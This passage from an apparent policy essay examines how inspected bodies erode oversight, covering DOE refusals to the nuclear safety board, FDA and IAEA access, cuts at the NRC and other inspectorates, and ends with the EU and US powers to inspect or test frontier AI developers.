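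According to Leone, Connery said in April 2019 that staff at a site other than Pantex had been refused entry to certain meetings "two times in a row". Connery didn't name the site.

Delays were more common than refusals, and a rough comparison between offices suggests that they came from the number of people who had to approve a reply. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, two offices of the department worked under the same order. The environmental office let contractors answer the Board's document requests directly, as long as they kept it informed. It received about 3,700 requests between January 2017 and July 2020 and dealt with the vast majority. The NNSA office required five senior managers to review every document before it left the site, and its typical response time grew much more, although it received only about 550 requests. At Los Alamos the roles were reversed, with the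 environmental office sending everything through a single approver while the NNSA let contractors reply. The delays therefore probably had little to do with either office's type of work or with the text of the order, which required neither procedure.

The department noted that it had supplied over 4,000 documents in about two years, but that total doesn't show whether the urgent items came in time. When the Board complained to the Secretary in 2020 about overdue requests at the two sites, the offices handed over most or all of the material shortly afterwards, which suggests they could have done so earlier.

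### Congress rewrites the statute

In December 2019, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2020 to settle most of the argument. It presented the changes largely as clarifications of powers the Board already had.

| Question | Order 140.1 (May 2018) | Statute as amended (December 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Board's mission cover workers? | No, only people beyond the site boundary | Yes, employees and contractors included |
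| Which facilities are open to it? | Hazard Category 3 and below exempt | All defence nuclear facilities, whatever their category |
| May the department withhold drafts? | Yes, case by case | No, but the Board may not publish them |
| How good must access be? | "Ready" | "Prompt and unfettered" |
| When may the Secretary refuse? | On five grounds | Only if a person lacks clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties |

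Congress also required the Board and the department each to report refusals to it every six months.

The amendment took time to change practice at the sites. In April 2020, four months after it passed, an NNSA official refused to let a resident inspector into a safety deliberation at Pantex, citing Order 140.1, which the department had not yet withdrawn. Its replacement, Order 140.1A, issued on 15 June 2020, omitted the offending clauses. Brouillette, by then Secretary, had meanwhile told Congress that he still regarded the Board as advisory and the department as solely responsible for protecting its workforce, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Urges Staff to Delve Deeper Into Nuke Sites* (2020).

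GAO reported in October 2020 that the original order had conflicted with the statute as it stood in 2018, before Congress intervened. The department disagreed, citing its draft legal opinion. GAO replied that the draft didn't explain why the department had changed its position on workers and didn't address the other conflicts.

GAO also saw a weakness in the amended law, which lets the Secretary refuse information to a person who doesn't need it for their duties. The Board read this as a check on individuals, such as an inspector asking about a weapon she isn't assigned to, but some of the department's lawyers suggested that it allowed more. GAO recommended a written agreement on what the provision meant, along with better training and clearer guidance on document requests. The Board and the department signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 February 2022 and a supplement that June. The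 department at first rejected the advice on training but later provided some, and GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented.

### The restrictions return in 2026

The agreement seems to have worked for about three years before the Board's requests began to go unanswered. In her January 2026 report to Congress, Board member Patricia Lee (2026) counted no formal refusals in the second half of 2025 but described a review that had failed anyway. Board staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments, where NNSA leaders were considering an exemption from the department's own safety requirements. The NNSA's experts had concluded that an exemption wasn't technically justifiable, but its leaders conditionally approved one while the Board was still waiting for a meeting.

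By July the position was much worse. Lee (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called the access problems the most significant in the Board's history. Some of the refusals followed a memorandum that senior department leaders had issued on 10 March. The NNSA had:

- shut the Board out of a regular call on which it shares safety problems and lessons across its sites
- withdrawn a weekly report from the Y-12 weapons plant because it contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information
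- blacked out parts of reports from Nevada that it said didn't concern defence nuclear facilities
- refused the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, on the ground that they were for internal use.

It had also barred Board staff from infrastructure planning meetings, which they had attended for a decade, and from a council that schedules nuclear experiments.

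None of the eight refusals in Lee's report was for lack of a security clearance. Two were because the information was predecisional, a reason Congress had ruled out in 2019. The NNSA withheld a schedule of experiments because it went beyond the Board's "specific mission and operational focus". That reason is close to the broad reading of "need" that GAO had warned about and the 2022 agreement was supposed to prevent.

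Most of the eight refusals closed a channel that used to bring the Board information every week or every few months without a request, so comparing them with thousands of documents may understate the loss. The count leaves out information that the Board no longer receives and does not think to request. Lee also listed overdue requests as "constructive" denials and said that the Board had been unable to review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

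This account comes only from the Board. The department had not answered the Board's letter of 29 April by the deadline a month later, and it did not immediately respond to the Exchange Monitor's request for comment for *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The NNSA may have better reasons than those Lee quotes. Still, her report gives dates and quotes the replies, so it is hard to dismiss the dispute as a misunderstanding. By then the Board had only one of its five members, which left it poorly placed to contest the restrictions.

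### Drug plants that know the date

Advance notice can also become routine when no order or law requires it, as it did in the FDA's foreign inspections. The FDA usually inspects American drug plants unannounced, but GAO told Congress in 2019 that the agency gave foreign plants as much as 12 weeks' notice. Inspectors needed visas, flights and interpreters, so it was easiest to agree on a date with the plant, which sometimes also supplied the interpreter.

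In 2014 the FDA's office in India began a pilot in which inspectors gave short notice or none. The journalist Katherine Eban later reported that the rate of inspections ending in the most serious grade rose by almost 60%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the office may have been picking more suspicious plants at the same time, so surprise may not explain the whole increase. The direction of the change matches results from Maricopa County, where inspectors found fewer violations once kitchens knew the inspection date. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015 without publicly explaining why, and Indian plants went back to getting advance notice.

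In 2022 Congress told the FDA to test unannounced foreign inspections again and compare them with announced ones, and inspectors ran a new pilot in India and China. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced visits to foreign plants. It said its inspectors had been finding serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though the foreign plants had been warned of inspections. Weeks earlier, the government had begun cutting about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. Inspectors were officially exempt, but unannounced foreign visits also depend on the staff who book travel. The expansion is only a policy, so a later commissioner could drop it quietly, as the agency dropped its earlier pilot in India.

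### Seven days' warning at immigration detention centres

For several years, a clause in the Department of Homeland Security's budget law has given members of Congress, who aren't inspectors, something close to a right of entry to facilities where the department detains immigrants. The department may not use money from that law to keep a member out, and members don't have to give notice. It also may not use the money to alter a facility temporarily so that a visiting member sees something different from usual.

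In June 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked members of Congress for 72 hours' notice and said the budget clause didn't cover its field offices because they were not detention facilities. The Department of Homeland Security then required seven days' notice. A group of House Democrats led by Joe Neguse sued in July (*Neguse v. ICE*). In December a federal judge, Jia Cobb, suspended the seven-day rule because she found that it probably violated the budget clause.

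The department reissued the rule in January 2026, saying it would enforce it with money from a 2025 law that had no such clause. Cobb temporarily blocked that version too in February, and doubted that the department could keep the two funds separate. The members had an unusually precise right, and a court acted on it within months. But Congress had written it as a limit on spending, so the department could look for other money, an option that a plain right of entry would not have left open.

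### What the IAEA can no longer see in Iran

Iran reduced the IAEA's access in stages. After Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites but not other places. For a while the agency's cameras kept running in workshops that make centrifuge parts, with Iran holding the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed. This left a permanent gap in the agency's records, because inspectors who return later can count the centrifuges they are shown but can't work out how many others Iran made in the meantime. In September 2023 Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group, according to the agency's director.

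In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. In July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA and made inspections subject to approval by the Supreme National Security Council. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, after the IAEA's governing board demanded information about the bombed sites and the uranium. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could not say where the uranium was.

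Iran's reason for refusing access is stronger than the Department of Energy's. Iranian officials argue that the sites are dangerous and that inspection findings could help someone bomb them again. The International Atomic Energy Agency can only reply that the safeguards agreement still applies.

### How restrictions build up, and what undoes them

These cases follow roughly the same sequence. The inspected body first redefines what inspectors may examine, then adds a waiting period or someone whose permission they need, and only later refuses access outright. The Department of Energy, ICE and Iran all began by redefining the scope of inspection, probably deliberately. A new definition of "public" or "detention facility" looks like a routine administrative change, and it gives no one the chance to photograph an inspector stopped at a gate. The new definition also makes later refusals look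 like ordinary application of the rules. The FDA's case is different because the agency itself gave the notice, and no plant had to ask for a change.

The Department of Energy never added a formal notice period, but its approval procedures had a similar effect. If five managers must sign off on a document, all five learn what the Board is interested in before the Board sees anything.

The remedies differed in how quickly they came and how long they lasted. The members of Congress got a first ruling in under five months. The Board waited 19 months for its amendment, another six for a new order and about 20 more for the agreement. By 2026 the department was again refusing things it was supposed to provide under all three. The FDA could resume surprise inspections whenever it chose because it had never lost the power to conduct them. In Iran, the one negotiated restoration of access lasted ten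 weeks.

The Board's statute is now about as strong as wording can make it, and the department has still refused. The members of Congress could challenge their refusal in court. The Board has relied on letters to the Secretary and reports to Congress, and neither carries a penalty like the fines that the European Commission imposes for a broken seal. The duty to report refusals every six months has still been useful, because it is the main reason anybody outside the two agencies knows about the eight refusals. But it covers only written requests that the Secretary denied, so a department that simply doesn't reply could report no refusals for that half-year. Lee added the overdue requests on her own initiative.

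## How reorganisation weakens an inspectorate that keeps its legal powers

If an inspectorate lacks the staff to make requests, the bodies it inspects don't need to refuse them. A labour inspector may have the legal right to enter a varnish factory at any hour, but she depends on her ministry to employ her, pay for her travel and let her publish what she finds. A minister who wanted fewer visits could ask parliament to repeal the right of entry, but would have to defend that in public. It is much easier to leave her post empty when she retires, which requires no change to the law.

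Governments also reorganise inspectorates for ordinary reasons, and some inspectors work better as a result. Governments usually cite duplication, cost or clearer accountability whether the change turns out well or badly, so the official reason doesn't help much in telling good changes from bad ones. What happens afterwards to the visits, findings and reports is a better guide.

### The Energy Department's own inspectors

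The Department of Energy regulates the safety of its own nuclear sites, so in addition to the outside Board, it has internal inspectors who check the managers and contractors running those sites. In 1985 it created the post of assistant secretary for environment, safety and health to do this work. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) warned that the department could downgrade the work because no law required it.

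In 2006 the department merged most of that office's responsibilities with those of a second office, which dealt with safety and security performance (Bellona, 2008), to form the Office of Health, Safety and Security. The new office wrote nuclear safety policy, inspected sites against it and helped to enforce it, so inspectors who thought a rule was badly written had the same chief as the people who wrote it. A Department of Energy organisational page lists four groups under the office's "Independent Oversight" heading. Only one evaluated environment, safety and health, while the others covered physical security, cyber security and emergency management.

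The stated goal was to strengthen oversight, but in October 2008 GAO reported that the department still needed to do so at its more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's summary, the merged office had no say in approving the safety analysis that each facility depends on, no staff at the sites, and gaps in its inspection schedule. It also lacked accurate information on how many nuclear facilities there were, without which it couldn't work out how often it visited each one.

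GAO also criticised the office for restricting public access to safety information, which it did partly to avoid alerting contractors to possible enforcement. That justifies silence before a visit, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results for long afterwards.

According to the journalist Lobsenz, the department hotly contested the report. GAO had measured the office against what it thinks an independent overseer needs, rather than comparing the number of inspections before and after the merger. Some of the gaps may also have existed before the merger, so the case is better evidence that the office was weakly designed than that it declined.

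In 2014 the department split the merged office again. Inspection and enforcement went to a new Office of Enterprise Assessments, which reported to the Secretary, and the policy work went to a separate office. This met part of GAO's criticism.

The arrangement lasted 11 years, until the department placed Enterprise Assessments under its Office of Management in November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* lists the office among those cut from the top-level organisation chart, but the briefing describes a move. The office that writes safety policy still reports directly to the Secretary, so the inspectors now rank below the people whose rules they apply.

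The department said the realignment would eliminate redundancies and ensure accountability. The briefing names no other office that duplicated the inspectors' work, so redundancy is hard to accept as a reason for moving them. Accountability is a better argument, because the Office of Management was also taking over many of the department's contracting officers, who can act on a bad finding when they next deal with the contractor. But the office took over project management too, and someone responsible for finishing projects on time may not welcome a report that one of them is unsafe. The move itself cancelled no inspections. If it does harm, the first signs will probably be slower or softer reports.

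A later change, Project Velocity, may matter more. The department announced it on 13 August 2026, revising 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelling four. The department describes this as a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. A letter to the department's acting inspector general, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), raises the concern that the changes eliminate standardised reporting of injuries and other incidents. Inspectors use such reports to decide where to go, and they can only record breaches of written requirements. Relaxing the directives could therefore reduce findings even if the number of inspectors and the plants themselves did not change.

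### A safety board with one member

In August 2018, three months after Order 140.1, the Board's acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, proposed cutting its staff by about a third, to 79, while nearly doubling the number of resident inspectors. Residents depend on the engineers in Washington for long technical reviews that they have no time to do themselves, though there was a reasonable case for having more residents. Congress stopped the plan, so nobody found out whether it would have caught more problems. In the defence act of December 2019, Congress set a minimum of 110 full-time staff.

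GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) puts the staff at about 110, so the minimum seems to have held. The agency's management also improved. In 2018 outside reviewers traced its troubles mainly to board members who couldn't work together. By 2025 the agency had fully carried out 36 of 41 recommendations from its reviewers, partly by appointing an executive director and writing down who decides what. Its score for staff engagement rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

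The Board was meanwhile losing members. The law provides for five, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but the Board has not had all five since 2017. It lacked its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. A 2019 reform then worsened the shortage. To remove members who wouldn't cooperate, Congress had barred members from staying past the end of their terms except to preserve a quorum. When the term of the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, ended on 18 October 2025, there was no quorum to preserve, so he had to leave. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee as the only member.

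Delays in appointing members also shorten the time they serve. A five-year term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Nomination and confirmation took more than a year for each of the last two members. Lee was sworn in nearly two years into her term, which ends in October 2027, and she can't serve a second.

After a year without a quorum, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. The Spokesman-Review expected it to lose the power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026. In August, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) reported that the Board still had only one member and blamed administrations of both parties for the vacancies. That autumn, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) said the White House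 had still not nominated enough people. A president can leave seats empty without issuing an order or giving a reason, so there is no official justification here to test.

The Board's daily work doesn't seem to have collapsed. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026) describes an active year, and Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the Board sent the department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium facility in October 2025. Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior staff the authority to require reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. Preserving that authority mattered because the Board uses it much more often than its power to make recommendations. In fiscal 2024 the Board sent 20 letters about safety issues, ten of which required a response. As of September 2025, its latest formal recommendation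 dated from January 2024.

So the vacancies deprived the Board of a power it seldom used, and they may also have weakened its standing. Department officials told GAO that the state of the Board made no difference to their daily dealings with it, but one member and several Board officials feared that the department would take its letters less seriously. The formal refusals of access that Lee reported in July 2026 are consistent with that fear. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the department has also withheld operational databases. A March memorandum from department leaders also explains some of the refusals, so it's hard to say how much the empty seats contributed. The DNFSB Office of Inspector General (2025) listed organisational health first among the agency's challenges and discussed the vacancies under that heading.

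### Closing the office that had to arrive unannounced

The immigration detention ombudsman at the Department of Homeland Security had an unusually strong mandate. When Congress created the office in December 2019, it told the ombudsman to inspect detention centres unannounced, including private ones and those run by states and counties. It also gave the office's staff unrestricted access to any part of a centre.

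On 21 March 2025 the department announced that it was eliminating the office. It also eliminated the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints, and a third office that helped people with immigration applications. About 300 people worked in the three. The department said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles, and a spokeswoman described them as internal adversaries. Any inspectorate that finds real problems will slow something down, so this complaint would apply to a good inspectorate as well as to one that wastes people's time.

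Three advocacy groups sued in April, arguing that the department couldn't abolish offices that Congress had established. The department replied in court that it had not abolished them and would carry out their statutory duties with fewer people. It could make this argument because the statute required unannounced inspections but didn't specify the number of inspections or inspectors, so an office with a handful of staff and one visit a year could claim to comply.

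Some inspections continued. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that holds the detainees, has its own detention inspectors, and the department's inspector general also visits some centres unannounced. But the number of people in immigration detention rose from about 40,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 by August. Even if the remaining inspectors made as many visits as before, visits per detainee would have fallen by about a third, not counting the loss of the ombudsman's own visits.

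The Pentagon similarly cut back the office that reviews tests of new weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a May 2025 memo from the defence secretary ordered savings. The savings from such a small office are negligible next to the $1.5 trillion budget the department later proposed for 2027, whereas a weapon that fails in service is very expensive.

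In 2026 the office also withdrew its public reports. The law requires it to post its annual reports to Congress online, but readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. An official said that adversaries could use AI tools to compile a profile of American military weaknesses from the reports. That worry is plausible for the technical details, but it doesn't explain very well why the office withdrew whole reports, some of which had been public for years, rather than just the sensitive passages.

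### Fewer inspection hours at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its right of entry and its two resident inspectors at each plant, but its mission has shifted and its other inspectors will spend less time on site. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In February 2026 the agency announced three new divisions, each combining licensing with inspection. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) gives the official reason as a "single point of accountability". Developers had complained, fairly, about dealing with separate offices. But the manager who now has to meet the licensing deadline also supervises inspectors whose findings could delay the decision.

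When the present inspection programme began in 2000, it took about 2,165 hours a year at each site. By early 2026 that had fallen to 2,012. In March the commissioners approved changes that, together with those made in 2025 and others planned for security inspections, reduce the hours by 38%. If the cut applies evenly, a typical site will get about 1,250 hours a year, or 24 a week instead of 39.

The NRC will also conduct some of the remaining inspections remotely when it thinks documents and interviews are enough. The scheduled video calls to kitchens in Maricopa County give some reason for caution about remote inspection.

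NRC staff had also wanted to stop sending a team on a fixed schedule to check whether plants find and fix their own problems. The commissioners kept that inspection but reduced it to once every three years. The NRC is also cutting the team from four people to two and the scope from four areas to one. This seems like an odd inspection to cut, because the less the agency inspects, the more it relies on plants to catch their own mistakes. The NRC will also rely more on plants for security drills, in which a mock force attacks the plant. By 2028 it will stop leading the drills and will watch the plants' operators run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) puts the proposed cut in security inspection hours at about 50%.

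The NRC has a better argument for its cuts than any of the other bodies. Its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets out 25 years of data. Events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the early years, despite a slight recent rise. The more serious inspection findings have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before, although part of that fall came from changed thresholds. A 2024 law with bipartisan support had already required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect, so the cuts didn't begin with the executive order.

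These figures show that plants got safer while inspectors spent about 2,000 hours a year at each site, but not what would happen at 1,250 hours. As in the inspection game, a low violation rate may last only as long as the visits do. Physical improvements are more likely to last, because nobody is likely to remove a better pump when the inspector stops coming, and the NRC credits plant modifications with much of the fall in serious findings. The NRC can probably cut some hours safely, but its data don't show how many. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee says that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

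Counting findings before and after the vote won't settle the question either, because the commissioners also raised the threshold at which inspectors must document a problem. Plants must still fix whatever inspectors point out, but inspectors will record fewer minor findings even if the plants stay the same. At least one staff member formally objected to this change while the agency was drafting it. Serious events and unplanned shutdowns are better measures because the new threshold doesn't affect them, but both vary from year to year, so it could take several years to distinguish a rise from chance.

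The agency's workforce also fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the changes and draws on GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026). Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and most of the people GAO spoke to weren't worried about safety. GAO thought it was too soon to say whether streamlining had made up for the losses.

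NRC figures show 144 retirements in about the first three months of 2026, more than the 117 in all of 2024. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced people. The White House's 2027 budget would also cut the NRC's inspector general, whose office audits the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as well, by 24%. In September 2026 a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the agency had studied the combined effect of these changes on independent oversight. Each change has its own justification, but a plant could cope with any one more easily than with all of them at once.

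### Reorganisations that improved inspection

The NRC's present inspection programme came out of an earlier overhaul that probably did help. Until 2000 the agency graded plants with a method that it later called inconsistent and overly subjective. The replacement specified which areas inspectors should examine at every plant and roughly how long they should spend on each, and it ranked findings by their effect on risk. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner called it a significant improvement. That is the agency's opinion of its own work, and plants were getting safer for other reasons too. Setting a fixed number of hours also let anyone calculate the size of the 2026 cut, a benefit that may not have been planned.

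The 2000 overhaul, the Energy Department's 2014 split and the Board's internal reforms changed how inspectors made decisions or whom they answered to, but reduced the amount of inspection little or not at all. The changes that look harmful removed people and visits, or put inspectors under a manager with other priorities. This is only a rough rule, drawn from a few American agencies. It also doesn't show whether a plan like Hamilton's, which would have cut specialists to pay for more inspectors on site, would be harmful. To test such a plan, an inspectorate could try it at a random half of its sites and compare the results, as the Danish hospital researchers did with advance notice of inspections.

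### Measuring erosion

An outsider could track five numbers to notice that an inspectorate is weakening before an accident reveals it, though each is easy to distort. They are visits per site, the share of visits that are unannounced, the vacancy rate, the number of management levels between the chief inspector and the top of the organisation, and the time from a finding to its publication.

| Number | How to count it | How it can mislead |
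|---|---|---|
| Visits per site | Visits or hours on site, divided by all the sites the law covers | Video calls count as visits, or new sites go uncounted |
| Share unannounced | Visits whose date the site learned on arrival, out of all visits | Someone phones ahead to arrange an escort |
| Vacancy rate | Empty posts, out of the posts the work needs | The department abolishes the empty posts |
| Levels to the top | Managers between the chief inspector and the minister or board | The chief has a direct line but never gets a meeting |
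| Time to publication | Median days from the visit to the public report | Reports that never appear drop out of the median |

The first two need to be read together. Suppose an inspectorate visits each site four times a year and announces one of the visits. With the detection rates from the notice model (0.8 without warning and 0.1 with it), it would detect a violation that is always present but quick to hide 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5 times a year on average. If it instead makes three visits and announces two, the figure drops to 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. The annual report would show 25% fewer visits, but the inspectorate would detect these violations 60% less often.

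Vacancy rates are most useful when they are reported for particular jobs. At the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office, staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 in fiscal 2025, leaving 45% of the posts it needed empty, according to Barber's *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds*. That rate covers everyone from accountants to engineers. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) is more informative because it reports shortages of facility representatives, the staff who watch contractors' work at the sites. New representatives need a year or more of training, so even a minister who changed course at once would wait that long for the first ones to qualify. At the Board, an overall staff vacancy rate would not show the problem, because the staff is near its legal minimum while four of the five seats are empty.

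The number of management levels between an inspectorate and the head of its organisation is the easiest of these measures to check, because it rarely changes and is usually shown on a published chart. Enterprise Assessments had no such level until November 2025, when it gained one. An extra level may do no harm under a sympathetic manager, but it gives one more person the chance to hold back a report. That delay would show up in the time to publication, as long as unpublished reports are counted as still waiting. The Pentagon's newest weapons test reports are still unpublished, so their delay is growing.

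## Government powers over frontier AI developers today

Few governments have an AI inspectorate. Most rely on testing institutes, reporting laws and general powers to demand documents, and by October 2026 very few of these arrangements gave officials the right to enter a developer's building. The clearest right of entry is in the European Union. It dates only from July 2026 and covers the products a developer builds, not the models inside them.

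### What the European Commission can demand about a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems, which are the products companies build around models. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over them start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

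Article 91 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation it must keep and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself. To do so, the Commission "may request access to the general-purpose AI model concerned through APIs" (the interfaces that software uses to query a model) or by other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall the model. Article 101 adds fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

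None of these articles gives officials a right to enter premises. Developers also get notice, because a request for access must state its reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. In the notice model, $n$ is whatever deadline the Commission chooses.

The scope, however, is very wide. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows the Commission to demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to change the system's state while evaluators use it. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. But the developer has to provide the access, and if it refuses, officials can fine it but can't go in and take it. That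 would be true even if "access to the infrastructure" included physical access to the servers, as a lawyer might argue.

The same regulation restores a little of the lost surprise by letting the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The developer then knows when the evaluation starts but not which questions the evaluators ask, which makes it harder to adjust a model's answers during the test. This doesn't prevent a developer from deleting records before the deadline or failing to disclose a second model.

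In its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft rules and asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of model security. The security objection seems stronger to me in principle, because a thief could also use any new route to the weights, and switching off the logs removes a record that might reveal the theft.

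The final text requires outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, but leaves the Commission to judge whether those protocols are good enough. The rights of defence look reasonable, since a developer facing a fine can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to answer them in writing.

The rules on independence are fairly strict. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice.

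In practice, the European Commission prefers to talk with developers. It calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and has told developers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". These dialogues are a good way to learn how a developer tests its models, but they are unlikely to uncover something it wants to hide.

### A right of entry that covers products

National authorities that check products such as toys and machinery have long had stronger powers. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 (European Union, 2024) gives them "the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products". To find breaches and collect evidence, they may also enter any premises a company uses for its business. The AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems.

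In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some of those systems to the AI Office. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office alone supervises a system built on a model from the same company or group, such as a frontier developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several categories even when one company makes both the system and the model, including AI for critical infrastructure and AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

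The AI Office received the inspection powers of a national authority. Article 75a lets its officials "enter any of the business premises, land or property located in the Union", copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Future of Life Institute's annotated text, *Article 75a*, marks every paragraph of the article as new. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge's review is as limited as it is for dawn raids in competition cases.

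The AI Office may enter a model developer's premises in the EU to inspect the developer's own chatbot or another system the Office supervises, but not to supervise the model itself under Articles 91 to 93. Descriptions of its powers often do not make this distinction clear. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, written during the negotiations, compared the inspection powers to those in competition law and described a right of access to the "premises, documents, employees and data" of AI operators. This is a fair description of the powers over systems. For the powers over models, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information and access, but no right of entry.

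Oddly, this division would let officials arrive unannounced to check the marks on AI-generated content, but they would have to write to the developer for its tests of whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks of that kind applies to the model. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then inspectors would enter mainly to check for banned practices or breaches of transparency duties. Those duties include the machine-readable marks that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes.

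Inspectors might still find the tests while looking for something else. Article 75a limits the use of what they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models, so a document about the model might be usable. Planning a visit around that possibility would be risky, though, because a briefing on a separate suspicion invalidated the inspections in *Deutsche Bahn*.

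The AI Office must notify a company when it formally opens an investigation, but it may use its inspection powers before then. If it wants an inspection to be a surprise, it should therefore inspect before opening the investigation. Even then, it must tell the national authority about the inspection, so more people know the date in advance.

A developer might also claim a right to two weeks' notice of an inspection, but courts would probably reject the claim. Regulation 2019/1020 gives companies at least 10 working days to be heard before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", except in urgent cases, and the Omnibus extends this right to providers of AI systems. The developer would have to argue that an inspection decision is such an order, but that reading would make the unannounced inspections in the same regulation almost impossible.

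Geography is a harder limit, because the leading American developers do most of their research in the United States and Article 75a applies only within the Union. But it covers data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", so an inspector in a Dublin office could ask staff to open files held on American servers. In a 2024 case about foreign subsidies, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a Commission demand for mailbox data that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept in China. A similar demand to an AI developer would have some chance of success, at least for files that its European staff can normally open.

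The AI Office will also need staff to carry out inspections. The Omnibus says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" but sets no minimum number of staff, whereas Congress set one for the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

### What American officials can ask for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the main federal testing body, and it tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These provided for access to major new models before and after release. Voluntary testing lets government specialists start work without a new law or a court fight, and they may know things about weapons that a company's own testers don't. But the developer decides which model they see and when, and it can later decline without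 breaking any inspection law.

Developers may have other reasons to cooperate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to let the government test it, but an auditor would have no standard to apply.

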